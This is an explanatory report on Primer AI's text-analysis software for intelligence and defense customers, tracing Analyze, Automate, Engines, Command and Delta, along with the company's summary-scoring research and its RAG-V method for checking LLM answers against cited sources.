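# Primer AI's software for intelligence analysts: Analyze, Extract, Command and the generative AI platform

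## Extracting names and summarizing documents: Analyze, Extract and Engines, 2015 to 2021

Primer Technologies (Primer, or Primer AI) is a San Francisco company that sells software for reading large collections of text. Its customers are mostly intelligence and defense organizations, along with some banks and large companies. Sean Gourley, a physicist from New Zealand who had co-founded the data-visualization firm Quid, started Primer in 2015 and kept it out of the press until October 2017, when the company disclosed $14.7 million in venture funding. Hackett reported in *AI Startup Raises Millions to Digest Intel for Spies, Financiers and Walmart* (2017) that one investor was In-Q-Tel, the investment arm of the US intelligence community, which also managed Primer's dealings with the spy agencies using the software. Gourley said he did not know which agencies they were. Walmart and GIC, Singapore's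 sovereign wealth fund, were also early customers. Primer raised $40 million in 2018, according to Global Venturing, and Primer (2021) announced another $110 million in June of that year.

These buyers all had too much to read. Kontzer, in *Speed Reader*, an article on the blog of Nvidia, the chipmaker whose processors Primer uses, estimated that a financial analyst had more than 200,000 words to read a day, which would take more than thirteen hours at 250 words a minute. Gourley demonstrated his solution to Hackett with a single page about Bitcoin, which the software had condensed from a long run of October headlines, with charts, maps, a timeline and links to more detail.

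### The early products

Analyze does this kind of condensing for analysts. It groups news articles into events, summarizes each event and lists the people, places, quotes and numbers in it. Primer also advertised a briefing tool that assembles the events, entities and images an analyst picks into a report, which the analyst can edit and export to PDF or Word. Analyze handles English, Russian and Chinese directly and machine-translates dozens of other languages first.

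Extract was for files a customer already held, such as emails, PDFs and text messages. The company's short description on SourceForge, a software directory, lists search beyond keywords, translation, image recognition and optical character recognition, which turns scanned pages into searchable text. The entry has no test results or user reviews, so there is little to judge Extract by.

Large customers also wanted models for tasks that Primer's own models did not perform. Primer's engineers had been building these by hand, at a price most customers could not afford. In April 2021 the company released Automate, which lets people who cannot program train a model from a spreadsheet of examples. *No-code A.I. is coming. Is your company ready?* (Kahn, 2021) reported that training took about 20 minutes and that 10 to 20 examples were enough to start. Primer's own estimate was higher, at a few dozen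 examples to start and a few hundred to approach human performance. Automate reduces the number of examples needed through active learning, which selects the texts the model is least certain about and prompts the user to label them. Primer claimed this could reduce the labelled data needed by a factor of up to 30.

An intelligence analyst might use Automate to train a model to answer a yes-or-no question. Primer's *Create A Custom AI Model to Automate Intelligence Workflows* gives the example of whether a document is about the Russian military. Kahn questioned Primer's annual fee, which was about a third of the cost of hiring a machine learning engineer, while one rival charged $145 a month. Kahn also warned that an organization whose staff build thousands of small models will struggle to keep track of what they all do.

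Engines, which went on sale in July 2021, gave customers direct access to Primer's models. It offered more than two dozen, already trained for tasks such as finding names, extracting key phrases and summarizing (Primer, 2021). A customer's software sends text to an engine over the web or an internal network and gets back structured data. The summarization engine, for example, returns a field named "summary". Primer's *Domain-specific models that work on your data* describes chaining two engines, one to sort documents into positive and negative and another to summarize each group. In *Text-reading AI will do your research for you* (Axios, 2021), Gourley gave the example of a financial firm running an engine on annual filings to find companies with growing exposure to competition from China. Customers could retrain the engines in Automate and run them on their own premises, which matters to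 agencies that cannot send documents outside.

### One news event in Analyze

Suppose a coast guard ship rams a fishing boat in disputed waters and forty news sites carry the story within a day. The articles reach Analyze through a feed from the news database LexisNexis. According to Primer's undated help page *How to Conduct a News Search*, the feed carries nearly a million documents a day from roughly 50,000 publications. The software extracts names, quotes and places from every article on arrival. When an analyst later searches for the incident, Analyze takes up to 5,000 of the most relevant documents and builds its results from what it has already extracted.

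Analyze combines reprints early. If twenty-five of the forty articles are copies of one wire story, it treats them as one document, which leaves sixteen. It then groups documents into events. Primer's *Events in News Search* defines an event as a set of unique documents with similar wording that appeared within a short time, and Primer's *News Themes* names two of the techniques used for the grouping. TF-IDF gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in one article and the rarer it is in the rest, so "trawler" counts for more than "officials". Articles are similar if their heavily weighted words overlap. Louvain clustering treats items as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar ones, and looks for groups with more internal links than chance would produce.

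Comparing every pair of documents takes a lot of computation, since a million documents make about half a trillion pairs. An engineering manager at Primer told Kontzer that clustering was the bottleneck when results took 20 minutes. In 2018 the company moved clustering to graphics processors and cut the wait to seconds.

Primer admits that the grouping has faults. Analyze may create a second event for the same collision when an article comes out some days later or names a minister the others left out. Analyze also groups related events into longer storylines, called themes. These can differ when an analyst runs the same search twice, because Louvain clustering has a random element, so saving the output would help anyone who may have to defend a finding later. Primer chose the general settings for ordinary English news and says it has to adjust them for other kinds of text.

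The significance filter then screens events by score. Primer's *Key Terms Glossary* lists factors in the score, including how central the search terms are to the articles, the quality of the publications, how many of them reported the event, and article length. With the filter at 0 or 1, the analyst also sees events that rest on a single document. At 3 or more, most of the remaining events have several documents behind them. Because the score favors events the press already treats as important, the filter would probably keep the collision, which has sixteen documents. It would probably drop a lone report in a local paper, from the evening before, of warning shots in the same waters, though that report may have been more useful to an intelligence analyst.

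Opening the event brings up three summaries, which Primer designed to stand on their own while bringing out different details. Tables beside them list the captain under people, the coast guard under organizations, the strait under locations, the count of injured crew under numbers, and the foreign minister's protest under quotes. The event may also carry a label from one of Primer's topic classifiers, such as "Diplomacy", which Primer defines in *What is an Event Type?* as covering non-military tensions between countries but not military posturing. Some events have a timeline of what came before and after. Analyze also marks the event's sentiment, but bases it on the title alone, so a hopeful headline on a grim story would produce the wrong result.

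Analysts can click on the number of times a person appears to see the original text of every mention, according to Primer's *People Within a News Search*. This is an early form of traceability, the ability to follow a generated statement back to its source passage. Primer documented such links for names and classifier labels, but not for the individual sentences of a summary.

### Finding names

The tables depend on named entity recognition (NER), which finds the names of people, organizations, places and other things in text and labels each by type. *A New State of the Art for Named Entity Recognition*, a Primer post probably from late 2019, judging by its examples, shows why this is harder than it sounds with a sentence containing "Paris Hilton" (a person), "the Hilton" (an organization) and "Paris" (a location). spaCy, a popular free tool, found all three names but labelled "Paris Hilton"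 an organization.

The usual score for NER is F1, which combines two quantities. Precision (P) is the share of the names a model marks that are right. Recall (R) is the share of the names actually in the text that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a report contains 20 names and a model marks 18 strings as names, 16 of them correctly, its precision is 16/18, or 0.89, and its recall is 16/20, or 0.80. Its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.84. F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. A model that marked one name correctly and missed the other 19 would have perfect precision but an F1 of about 0.10.

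Primer reported an F1 score of 95.6% on CoNLL-2003, the standard test at the time, which it said was more than two points higher than a recent model from Facebook's AI research group. The company had further trained XLNet, a general language model of the time, on a more varied set of hand-labelled documents, including financial, scientific and defense-related ones. Primer also said the result matched human performance, reasoning that individual annotators disagree with the consensus label about 15% of the time. That comparison is loose because a disagreement rate and an F1 score measure different things.

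The result was respectable for a small company, which said it had beaten the published scores of Google and Facebook, but it is weak evidence about performance on military text. The CoNLL data are edited Reuters news articles from 1996 and 1997, with four labels: person, organization, location and miscellaneous. They have no label for a weapon, a vehicle or a military unit, and include nothing resembling a field report full of abbreviations. Primer made much the same complaint about the narrowness of the data and added other documents for that reason, but it gave no separate score for the defense material.

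The post contains a hint that the model performed less well on other data. Primer wrote that it did best on people, with precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.95, which give an F1 of about 0.945. An overall score cannot be higher than the score for the best category, so these figures must come from a different test from the one that produced 95.6%, presumably on Primer's own more varied data. The gap may be small for people, but Primer gave no numbers for organizations and miscellaneous names, where the model did worse.

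### Linking names across documents

Primer also ran the model on a transcript of Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress in October 2019. The model took about five seconds to process more than 50,000 words and extract 271 names. The printed list mistakenly includes "Inaudible", a transcriber's note, as a person and "terrorists" as an organization. It also has separate entries for "Zuckerberg", "Mark Zuckerberg" and "Mr Zuckerberg". An analyst who wants everything about one person therefore also needs entity linking, which determines which mentions in different documents refer to the same person or thing.

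The fullest account of this step, *Our technology*, describes Primer's platform as of 2026. The platform labels more than 20 types of entity, including weapons, vehicles, diseases and currencies. Primer's earlier Automate data sheet lists extraction of weapons systems as a planned feature. For each name, the software stores the exact positions in the document where the name begins and ends (a character-level source span), so that a user can check the extraction against the original wording.

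The software links mentions of people and organizations in stages. It first looks for aliases within a document, such as "FBI" for "Federal Bureau of Investigation". It also compares the context around the mentions. Cases that remain ambiguous go to a language model that Primer has fine-tuned, or trained further, for this task. "The Bureau" is a likely example, because it could refer to many offices and only the surrounding text shows which one. All three forms should end up linked to one entry in Primer's knowledge base. For weapons, vehicles and the remaining types, the software uses a simpler method, in which an algorithm groups similar mentions such as "MQ-9 Reaper" and "Reaper drone".

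Primer gives no error rate for any of this. Linking errors can be hard to spot: if the software merges two men with the same name, every chart of their contacts is wrong, even though each extracted name matches its source. The source span confirms that the name appears but doesn't identify which man it refers to. Analyze also suggested a person or organization as a search term only after Primer had found at least 1,000 mentions in its data. This worked for heads of state and large companies, but an analyst looking for an obscure middleman had to use keywords.

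### Scoring summaries: BLANC and ESTIME

Primer promised reports of "human quality". The standard method for measuring a summary's quality, ROUGE, counts the words it shares with one written by a person, so someone has to write a reference summary for every document. In *Fill in the BLANC* (2020), Primer researchers Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and Bohannon proposed a measure that needs no reference summary. They reasoned that a good summary should help a reader understand the document, and used a language model as the reader.

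The model is BERT, which Google trained to fill in missing words. The procedure takes the document one sentence at a time and hides some of the words. BERT tries to restore them twice, once with the summary placed in front of the sentence and once with filler of the same length, consisting of nothing but periods. The filler is there so that the length of the input cannot affect the comparison. After every sentence has had its turn, the score is

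$$\text{BLANC} = \frac{N_{\text{help}} - N_{\text{base}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

where $N_{\text{help}}$ is the number of words restored with the summary, $N_{\text{base}}$ the number restored with the filler, and $N_{\text{total}}$ the number hidden. If BERT restores 620 of 1,000 hidden words with the summary and 500 without, BLANC is 0.12. Typical values lie between 0, for a useless summary, and 0.3.

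BLANC scores track human judgment modestly. On 855 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, their correlation with average human ratings was 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On the 300 of those summaries that people had written, it was 0.34. Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares word frequencies without a language model, did slightly better on both, at 0.28 and 0.37. BLANC did better on some harder subsets, such as very short summaries of long articles. Human judges were also inconsistent, and BLANC agreed with the panel's average at least as well as about 30% of the individual annotators did. BLANC also favors summaries that are long in proportion to the text, so comparisons are fair only between summaries of similar length.

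For intelligence work, BLANC's more serious weakness is that it often misses factual errors. In *Sensitivity of BLANC to human-scored qualities of text summaries* (2020), Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and colleagues found that hiding every second word instead of every sixth improved the measure, and they reported a correlation of 0.343 with overall ratings on one set of news summaries. They then had three annotators look for factual errors in the same 300 machine-written summaries. The annotators agreed on 65 errors in 44 summaries, and the most common kind was a wrong name. BLANC's correlation with the errors was only -0.14. In a second test, the researchers swapped names within 1,500 Daily Mail summaries written by people. The score should have fallen every time, but it fell in only 56% of cases and rose in 32%, perhaps because a summary with one wrong name still helps BERT restore most of the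 other words.

Primer's next measure, ESTIME, checks a summary word by word for inconsistencies with its source document. Vasilyev and Bohannon presented it in *Estimation of Summary-to-Text Inconsistency by Mismatched Embeddings* (2021). ESTIME hides a word in the summary, uses BERT to compute a numerical representation of the gap from the surrounding words, and finds the place in the source with the most similar context. If the source has a different word there, ESTIME counts a possible error. For example, if a summary gave the wrong name for a minister who resigned, ESTIME would, if the method works, find the source's sentence about the resignation and detect that the names differ.

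ESTIME did work better than BLANC. On 1,600 machine-written summaries that experts had rated for factual consistency, its correlation with the ratings was 0.374, against about 0.20 for BLANC. In a harder test, the researchers took 2,000 summaries written by people and made a copy of each with three plausible wrong words in it. ESTIME's correlation with the presence of errors was 0.169, more than double BLANC's best of 0.076 but still very low. (The two ESTIME figures come from different settings; the one that reached 0.374 in the first test reached only 0.138 in this one.) A score this weak might help in comparing large batches of summaries, but an analyst could not use it to decide whether to trust a single summary.

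ESTIME also can check only the words of a summary that occur in the source, a limit the same researchers acknowledged in December 2021. In *Consistency and Coherence from Points of Contextual Similarity* (2021), Vasilyev and Bohannon replaced the test for identical words with one for similar meaning, so that paraphrases could also be checked. The correlation with expert ratings of consistency hardly changed, from 0.39 to 0.40 on a slightly larger set. They hoped to make it possible to check any claim, meaning a single factual statement, against a text. Primer later gave that task to RAG-V, the checking step in its generative products.

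## Monitoring news and social media: Primer Command, 2020 to 2026

Primer had already been working on the claims in foreign propaganda for more than a year when its researchers expressed that hope in December 2021. On 1 October 2020, Primer (2020) announced a multi-million-dollar contract with the US Air Force and Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which oversees US special forces, to address disinformation, or falsehoods spread deliberately. Primer promised software that would identify suspected disinformation and assess whether it was true, and a live dashboard on which commanders could follow events. It expected to finish the first versions within twelve months. The dashboard became Primer Command, which monitors news and social media and sends alerts.

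### The disinformation contracts

John Bohannon, Primer's director of science, demonstrated the early system on the fighting between Armenia and Azerbaijan. According to Defense One's *Can AI Detect Disinformation?* (2020), the system collected news and posts about an event such as a missile strike, grouped them by who was saying what, and tracked how each group's account changed. The reporter thought this told the user much the same things as a newspaper story. Primer hoped to score claims for accuracy, but the system could not yet do so. Military users would first have to mark which sources they found credible, and the software would learn from their choices.

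Primer also analyzed the same war for Wired. Knight (2020) reported in *The AI Company Helping the Pentagon Assess Disinfo Campaigns* that the system had used thousands of public news sources to identify an information campaign. *Propaganda Watch*, an item in the AI newsletter The Batch, adds that Russian outlets were promoting the idea that Turkey was supplying troops to Azerbaijan, which only Russian sites had reported. That pattern is a reason for suspicion, but a true story that one country's press reported first would look the same. Bohannon described a more modest aim to The Batch than the one Primer had announced. He said, "We are not making a truth detector", and described the system as a way for analysts to see patterns.

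A second Air Force contract, worth $1 million, dealt with COVID-19. Nextgov's *Air Force Turns to Machine Learning to Fight COVID-19 Disinformation* (2020) reported that Primer would add detectors for bots and machine-written text by the second quarter of 2021. In a sales sheet from about that time, Primer predicted that models like GPT-3 would make it largely impossible for most commercial tools to detect machine-written text. In 2025, Primer announced a partnership with Reality Defender, whose software looks for AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

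Dispute detection was the part that lasted. In the sales sheet's example, the software finds that articles disagree about China's treatment of the Uyghurs, extracts the claims, and sorts them, with their sources, into a US side and a Chinese side. Command later used this to put a "Disputed Information Detected" warning on news articles. Primer tells users that a dispute does not necessarily mean disinformation and leaves the judgment to them. A lie that no one had yet contradicted would presumably get no warning.

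### The launch, and what Yonder added

Primer introduced Command on 20 September 2021, three weeks after the last US troops left Afghanistan. The company had planned to launch it later that year, according to Primer's *Free Access to New AI Tool for Continuous Updates on Afghanistan* (2021), but brought the launch forward and gave national security users free access until the end of November. Primer also added a feature that wrote situation reports on individual Afghan provinces. The company called the tool a prototype in a handout, and was still recruiting beta testers during the Ukraine crisis, probably in early 2022. The September 2021 release was therefore early access, and Primer does not seem to have announced a general release.

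On 7 June 2022, Primer bought Yonder, a company in Austin, Texas, that studied online influence campaigns, according to Mergr's *Primer Mergers & Acquisitions*. That was almost nine months after the launch, so the purchase cannot have contributed to it.

Yonder probably contributed to later versions of Command. In February 2021, Yonder's *New AI Platform Launched to Help Brands Meet Threat of Disinformation* described the company's business as finding the hidden groups that control and amplify online narratives. Primer's *Combat Misinformation*, a 2022 handbook whose examples date from before the purchase, calls such groups "factions" and rates each narrative's likely impact and direction. Command later offered the same measures under the same names. Primer hasn't said outright that they came from Yonder, but it is hard to see another explanation.

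### One alert in Command

Suppose the analyst who read about the coast guard collision in Analyze wants to hear about the next one within minutes. Command can do this with a monitor, or standing search. Command has been called Pulse inside the software since January 2025, according to Primer's *Jan 2025 Release Notes* (2025), and Primer's *Pulse User Guide* explains how to set up a monitor. The analyst enters "coast guard", "trawler" and "fishing boat", and requires a match from a second list: "rammed", "ramming", "collided" and "collision". That makes 3 × 4 = 12 combinations, out of a maximum of 1,000. The shared lists match exact forms only, so leaving out "ramming" would miss some posts.

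Next the analyst draws a circle on a map around the strait. This geofence keeps only items that are tagged with a location inside the circle or mention a place there. Primer estimates that 1 to 2% of posts on X have a location tag, so the filter depends mostly on place names in the text. If a fisherman posts that a coast guard ship has rammed his boat but doesn't name the strait, the monitor will probably miss it.

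Command draws on more than 60,000 news sources and over a dozen social platforms, according to Primer's *Gain real-time operational clarity* in August 2026. SoftwareOne, a reseller, put the volume at up to 5 million posts and articles a day in its March 2026 listing, *Primer Command*. Primer's other figures differ. The 2021 launch announcement claimed more than 80,000 sources, but counted news and social media together. The user guide gives more than 50,000 news sources, all from LexisNexis, and names 17 social sites, ranging from X and Weibo to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront. Coverage of many sites is partial. On Telegram, for example, Primer collects about 11,000 channels. In September 2022 Primer signed up Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, to supply data from Telegram, Reddit, Discord and the dark web.

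A single monitor collects far less, with an initial quota of 500 X posts an hour, plus 4,000 an hour from the other social sites combined. Once it reaches a quota, Command collects only 1% of the matching posts for the rest of the day. If the collision drew 20,000 X posts an hour, the monitor would reach its quota in 90 seconds and then collect about 200 an hour. It would still pick up a widely copied post, but would have only about a 1% chance of collecting an eyewitness's only post. This is a serious limit for a tool meant for breaking news, and Primer does not mention it on its sales pages.

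Command translates social media posts from more than 125 languages into English, though other Primer pages give the number as 100. It translates a post only after two language detectors identify the same language. English search terms also find matching posts in other languages, but Chinese terms find only posts containing Chinese characters.

The software then uses NER to list the people, organizations and places, and labels each post positive, negative or neutral. Primer's threat classifier flags posts about airstrikes, kidnappings, riots and similar events, and two others cover humanitarian needs and cyberattacks. The analyst can combine these filters, for instance to see only negative posts that mention the foreign minister.

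A large language model (LLM), which is trained to predict text and can write summaries on request, writes a new summary of the social feed every ten minutes. A "References" button shows citations for each summary, making it easier to trace to its sources than the event summaries in Analyze. The user guide gives no error rate for the summaries or the citations.

Command sends the email when activity in the news, on social media or in both exceeds a volume that the analyst has set for a chosen period. An earlier sales sheet, Primer (2022), also mentions alerts triggered by key terms, but the guide describes only volume alerts. Like the significance filter in Analyze, a volume alert favors widely reported events. To catch a lone report of warning shots, the analyst would have to set the threshold so low that ordinary chatter would also trigger the alert. By default, a monitor stops collecting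 if nobody opens the application for seven days, so an analyst who relies on the emails could miss later events.

For a fuller account, the analyst can generate a situation report (SITREP), which takes a minute or two and covers events, key people, numbers, quotes and activity on X. According to the guide, the user has to request each SITREP. Scheduled reports, which run daily, weekly or monthly, cover "social narratives", groups of similar posts from several platforms.

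These scheduled reports include the measures that probably came from Yonder, and one called inauthenticity:

$$\text{Inauthenticity} = \frac{\text{posts from spam-like accounts}}{\text{all posts in the narrative}}$$

Primer counts an account as spam-like if 90% of its posts are copies, it has made at least ten such posts in seven days, and it does not post or engage with original content. An operator could avoid the label by giving each account its own wording, which an LLM can do cheaply. The guide lists eleven platforms where Primer looks for this behavior, and X is not one of them. Command's labels can also understate a score. Primer's *Empowering decisions with AI-powered open-source intelligence (OSINT)* (2024) shows a narrative that scores 48% where 2% is typical, which Command calls "slightly high".

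### Command in use

The best-known public account of Command in a crisis concerns the first weeks of the Israel-Hamas war. Demarest (2023) watched a demonstration at an Army convention in Washington days after the October attack and described it in *How an AI company parsed misinformation early in Israel-Hamas war*. The software sorted material about the war into a continuously updated timeline and mapped some items to show where posts were concentrated. Chris Lacy, who ran the demonstration, said he had set up a monitor as soon as the news broke.

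Primer's chief executive, Sean Moriarty, said Command flagged misinformation by comparing sources, finding where their information conflicted, and scoring it. He did not explain what the score measured or give an example of a rumor Command had caught. The demonstration is good evidence that Command could organize many posts quickly, but little evidence that it could identify the false ones.

The Washington Times (2024) described Command as shown at a Defense Department symposium in February 2024. One panel showed live posts from nearly two dozen social sites and tens of thousands of news sources, and another showed where a conversation was happening and who was involved. Mark Brunner, president of Primer's federal business, said that National Security Agency analysts used the platform to supplement their own cybersecurity signals. The agency declined to comment. Moriarty would not guarantee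 that Primer could detect the next leak of classified documents on Discord, but said it would make the work much faster.

Bohannon told the newspaper that Primer was still working on how to distinguish an intent to harm from satire, hyperbole and other cultural expressions. A soccer fan who writes that the referee should be shot uses much the same words as someone planning a shooting. Two years earlier, in a post about the Beijing Olympics, Primer (2022) had suggested that security teams check alarming posts against the news feed beside them. The news feed can confirm an explosion that has already happened, but there is usually no news report to confirm a threat of future violence.

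The same article raised the problem of separating foreign disinformation from rhetoric that is offensive but legally protected. Bohannon's work on intent would help only partly, because a foreign campaign may not threaten anyone, and an angry American may sound threatening without being a threat. Command's filters don't separate foreign speakers from American ones either. A geofence matches places that people mention, and the inauthenticity score measures copying, whatever the poster's nationality. The faction profiles also list a group's leading accounts and rate its politics on a scale from far left to far right. One faction in the 2022 handbook is called "Don't Tread", an apparent reference to an American political slogan. Primer generally says that human experts should investigate what the software flags, which in practice leaves each customer responsible for staying within the legal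 limits.

The third account, from the public affairs firm Agenda, involves no reporter. According to Primer's case study *Agenda* (2022), the firm used Command and Analyze to watch for risks to clients that included NATO and USAID. Its chief executive, Doug Turner, said the firm relied on Primer over all other platforms for early warning. Agenda measures accuracy and reporting time, and the case study reports that both improved but gives no figures. Much of the case study's wording also appears in Primer's sales sheet about an unnamed company's security team, so it reads more like an advertisement than an evaluation.

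Nobody appears to have published a count of Command's false alarms or missed events, in these cases or elsewhere. Measuring them would not be especially hard. A tester could choose a few hundred known incidents, set up monitors in advance of each, and record which ones triggered an alert, how soon, and how many other alerts arrived in the meantime.

### Command's standing in late 2026

Primer's *Our products* still listed Command on 22 August 2026, along with Delta, a platform for answering questions from documents, and an API that lets customers' software use Primer's tools. By 21 November, the product panel under the old launch announcement showed only Delta. On 24 November, Primer's home page, *From data to decision*, listed Delta and the API.

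There is no known announcement that Primer has withdrawn Command. Primer's *Newsroom* had none on 3 June 2026, but that was before the pages changed. Primer may have merged Command into Delta. The November home page lists searches of public information and scheduled AI briefings as general features of the platform, and a 2026 sheet for special operations teams, Primer's *Decision Advantage in the Information Environment*, still advertises continuous monitoring of open sources. Neither source shows whether existing customers can still use Command or new ones can buy it.

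## Answering questions from retrieved documents: Delta and RAG-V, 2023 to 2026

Delta, which may have absorbed Command, is Primer's platform for searching a customer's own documents and asking questions about them. An LLM writes the answers, so Primer had to deal with hallucination. The company uses that word for any statement in an answer that the cited sources do not support, even if the statement is true.

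### Why language models hallucinate

In *A foundation for trustworthy AI in Army intelligence and operations*, John Bohannon, by then a vice president at Primer, blamed the way LLMs learn. He described training as a fill-in-the-blank game in which the model receives snippets of web pages, about a trillion words in all, and guesses what comes next. The model picks up many facts this way, but it always produces a plausible continuation, whether or not it is true.

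Bohannon asked ChatGPT for a profile of Yurii Shchyhol, the head of Ukraine's cybersecurity service. Most of it was correct, but ChatGPT wrote that Shchyhol was born in Kyiv on 12 February 1970 and had a degree in telecommunications engineering from Kyiv Polytechnic. According to the documents Bohannon used for comparison, he was born on 5 November 1983 in Zazymia, outside Kyiv, and graduated from the National University of the State Tax Service in 2006. ChatGPT also wrote that he joined the communications service in 1995, when he was about 11. Most people would expect a communications chief to have an engineering degree, so a model can easily make that mistake and a reader can easily miss it.

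Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches relevant documents and then instructs the model to answer only from them. If the documents don't give a person's birthplace, for example, the model should leave it out. RAG also lets a model use secret or recent material that was never in its training data. However, models do not always follow the instruction, and they sometimes confuse who did what in the documents. Bohannon estimated that 5 to 10% of answers still contained errors.

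### Ask the News

Ask the News is a small RAG system for news searches. According to Primer's undated help page of the same name, the software splits each article into sentences and computes an embedding, a numerical representation of meaning, for each one. It does the same with the user's question and looks for sentences with similar embeddings. It then sends five to seven snippets from the best matches to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which writes an answer with citations. The tool covers more than 50,000 English-language news sources over about 30 days, but no social media.

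One of Primer's sample questions is where Xi Jinping has visited. An answer based on seven snippets may not cover a busy month of travel, even if the articles listed below it do. The answer may also miss the latest visit, because sorting the list by date doesn't change it. Embeddings can also lose the relationships between words. Primer admits, for example, that a question about the tanks Russia used against Ukraine will also bring up the tanks Ukraine used against Russia.

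Primer warns on the help page that the same query can produce different answers or none at all. Some of the variation comes from new articles and some from the model's inconsistency. Primer also trained the model to be conservative, so it may not answer when the snippets seem inadequate. An analyst therefore can't treat a missing answer as evidence that nothing happened. Primer tells users to check the facts against the references and not to copy answers into formal reports.

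### Delta, Enterprise and Delta again

Primer (2023) announced the general availability of Delta on 27 April 2023. Delta was then mainly a tool for extracting, exploring and summarizing information. Primer was still working on putting LLMs into customers' own environments and providing a source for each sentence the models wrote.

The online copy of that announcement now calls the product "Primer Enterprise Platform" because Primer later replaced the name in old posts. The product was originally called "Delta", the name used in both Primer's June 2023 funding announcement and VentureBeat's report on the funding, *Military contractor Primer announces $69M round to build AI*.

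The date of the first renaming is less certain, but it was probably 2025. In October 2024 Primer referred only to its "AI platform", and Carahsoft's reseller page, *Primer Solutions for the Public Sector*, still listed Delta that December. Primer's product sheet *Intelligence Analysis* (2025) uses the name Enterprise.

Primer returned to the name "Delta" in 2026, a few pages at a time. Amazon's marketplace used the name in April and may never have dropped it. Primer's *Knowledge discovery* still used "Enterprise" in July, but the main product page used "Delta" by 22 August. Primer does not seem to have announced either change.

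### From document to answer

Delta does much of its processing when a document arrives, before anyone asks a question. It extracts and links the entities, as described earlier, divides the text into passages, and extracts the claims. Primer illustrates claim extraction with a sentence about unauthorized drones on the US-Mexico border in the second half of May 2025, which the software splits into five claims. The first is that several such incidents occurred there in that period. The next three each link the incidents to one drone model, either the Dragonfish, the Skydio 2+ or the Black Hornet Nano. The last is that other models were also involved.

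An analyst can now search for one drone model and find the statement about it. But only the first claim has a date and a place. The other four refer to "the incidents", so a reader who finds one of them alone has to go back to the source to identify the incidents. The source spans let the reader do this, as they do for names.

The software also attaches access permissions to material when it arrives and enforces them when retrieving and displaying it. Primer says it can restrict individual passages within a document. Two analysts with different clearances could therefore ask the same question and get different answers, each faithful to the material that analyst is allowed to see.

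A user can search by meaning or with Boolean terms such as AND and NOT. Delta retrieves the matching passages, and a model writes an answer or summary from them. Other views show the same material as a timeline, a map, a network of people and organizations, or a profile of a single person or organization.

The Primer API lets customers use many of these functions in their own software. According to Primer's *Put our AI into your systems*, a program can search the documents, group related claims into narratives, or ask for a person's affiliations and quotes with the supporting text. It can also freeze its search results as a "document set", so every later analysis uses the same documents. Primer calls the results deterministic, meaning the same request always gives the same output. A frozen set prevents new articles from changing an analysis, but it wouldn't by itself stop an LLM from wording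 a summary differently the second time.

### BabyBear: sending only the hard cases to the large model

Delta uses small, specialized models alongside LLMs, partly to save money. Khalili, You and Bohannon (2022), in *BabyBear*, described one way to divide the work, which they called inference triage. A large model (the "mamabear") labels a batch of texts, and a small, cheap one (the "babybear") learns to copy its labels. For each new text $x$, the system then chooses between them:

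$$\text{label}(x) = \begin{cases} M_b(x) & \text{if } c_b(x) > t \\ M_m(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $M_b$ and $M_m$ are the small and large models, $c_b$ is the small model's confidence in its label, and $t$ is a threshold. A higher $t$ sends more texts to the large model. Engineers set the threshold based on how much accuracy they are willing to lose.

On tweets labelled by emotion, the small model handled about 64% of the texts and cut graphics processor time from 20.8 minutes to 7.4. Overall accuracy was 87%, below the researchers' 90% target, although they report more than 90% in their conclusion. On a second task, labelling tweets as positive, negative or neutral, accuracy was 96%, but the time fell only from 31.4 minutes to 22.5. This is a saving of 28%. The paper gives 39%, which appears to be the gain in speed.

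The potential savings were smaller for finding names, because the small model could screen out only sentences without names, which made up 645 of the 3,453 test sentences. Adding a medium-sized model between the small and large models raised the saving to 33% and kept the F1 score above 95%.

Primer's press release *AI-powered search, discovery, and analysis tailored to your mission* (2024) advertised a larger reduction in processor use, "up to 90%", without giving an experiment to support it. The published tests support a reduction of roughly a third to two thirds at best, depending on the task, although some customers' work may be easier to triage than tweets.

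### Deployment and prices

Delta runs in the cloud, on customers' own servers, on networks with no outside connection, and in places where communications are poor or jammed. Primer's *Trusted, reliable AI for the world's most critical organizations* lists an authority to operate on JWICS, the top-secret network of the US intelligence community. In September 2023, Primer (2023) announced that Delta would meet federal cloud security requirements, including those for sensitive unclassified defense data, by running in an environment for which the software company Palantir already had accreditation. Gülen (2025) reported in *Primer Technologies’ AI platform now available in AWS Secret Region* that Delta had become available in Amazon's cloud for secret data.

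In *For artificial intelligence to be mission-critical, it must hallucinate less* (2024), a sponsored post in Breaking Defense, a Primer executive asked readers to imagine a suitcase-sized system analyzing intercepted messages aboard an aircraft. He did not say that such a system was in use. Isolated systems limit the choice of model, which matters because Primer (2024) found that open source LLMs hallucinated more than GPT-4.

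In November 2026, *Primer Delta*, the product's page on AWS's public marketplace, listed prices of $29 an hour for a small host and $51 for a medium one. The charge depends on how long the host runs, not on how many people use it. Running a host continuously for 30 days would cost $20,880 for the small size or $36,720 for the medium, possibly plus Amazon's infrastructure charges. The page had no customer reviews.

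### How RAG-V checks an answer

RAG-V (RAG-Verification) is Primer's attempt to catch the errors that RAG leaves behind. It resembles fact-checking at a magazine, where the checker asks whether the cited sources support each statement. A false statement that matches a false source will pass. The procedure has six steps:

1. An LLM writes an answer from the retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The software splits the answer into claims, keeping track of the sentence each one came from and the source it cites.
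3. For each claim, an LLM receives the question, the full answer, the claim and the cited sources. It returns a yes or no verdict with an explanation. The software checks all the claims at the same time.
4. If any claims fail, an LLM receives the explanations along with the question, sources and answer, and rewrites only the sentences that contain those claims.
5. The full text goes through the checks again, and the process repeats if anything fails.
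6. The user gets the answer, with a warning about any error that remains.

Primer considered simpler ways to correct errors. According to Primer's *The art of error correction with RAG-V* (2024), deleting a bad sentence is fast but can leave an answer incomplete or change a paragraph's meaning. Rewriting the whole answer generally works, but most errors need only a change of wording in one sentence. Checking the full text again is sensible, since the rewrite may introduce a new error.

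The last step comes from Primer's July 2024 account, written when the LLM still rewrote whole answers. Later accounts describe the loop but not when the software stops retrying and shows the user a warning. The most retries Primer had observed was six, though this is not a fixed limit. An answer that needed six retries would go through the checks seven times.

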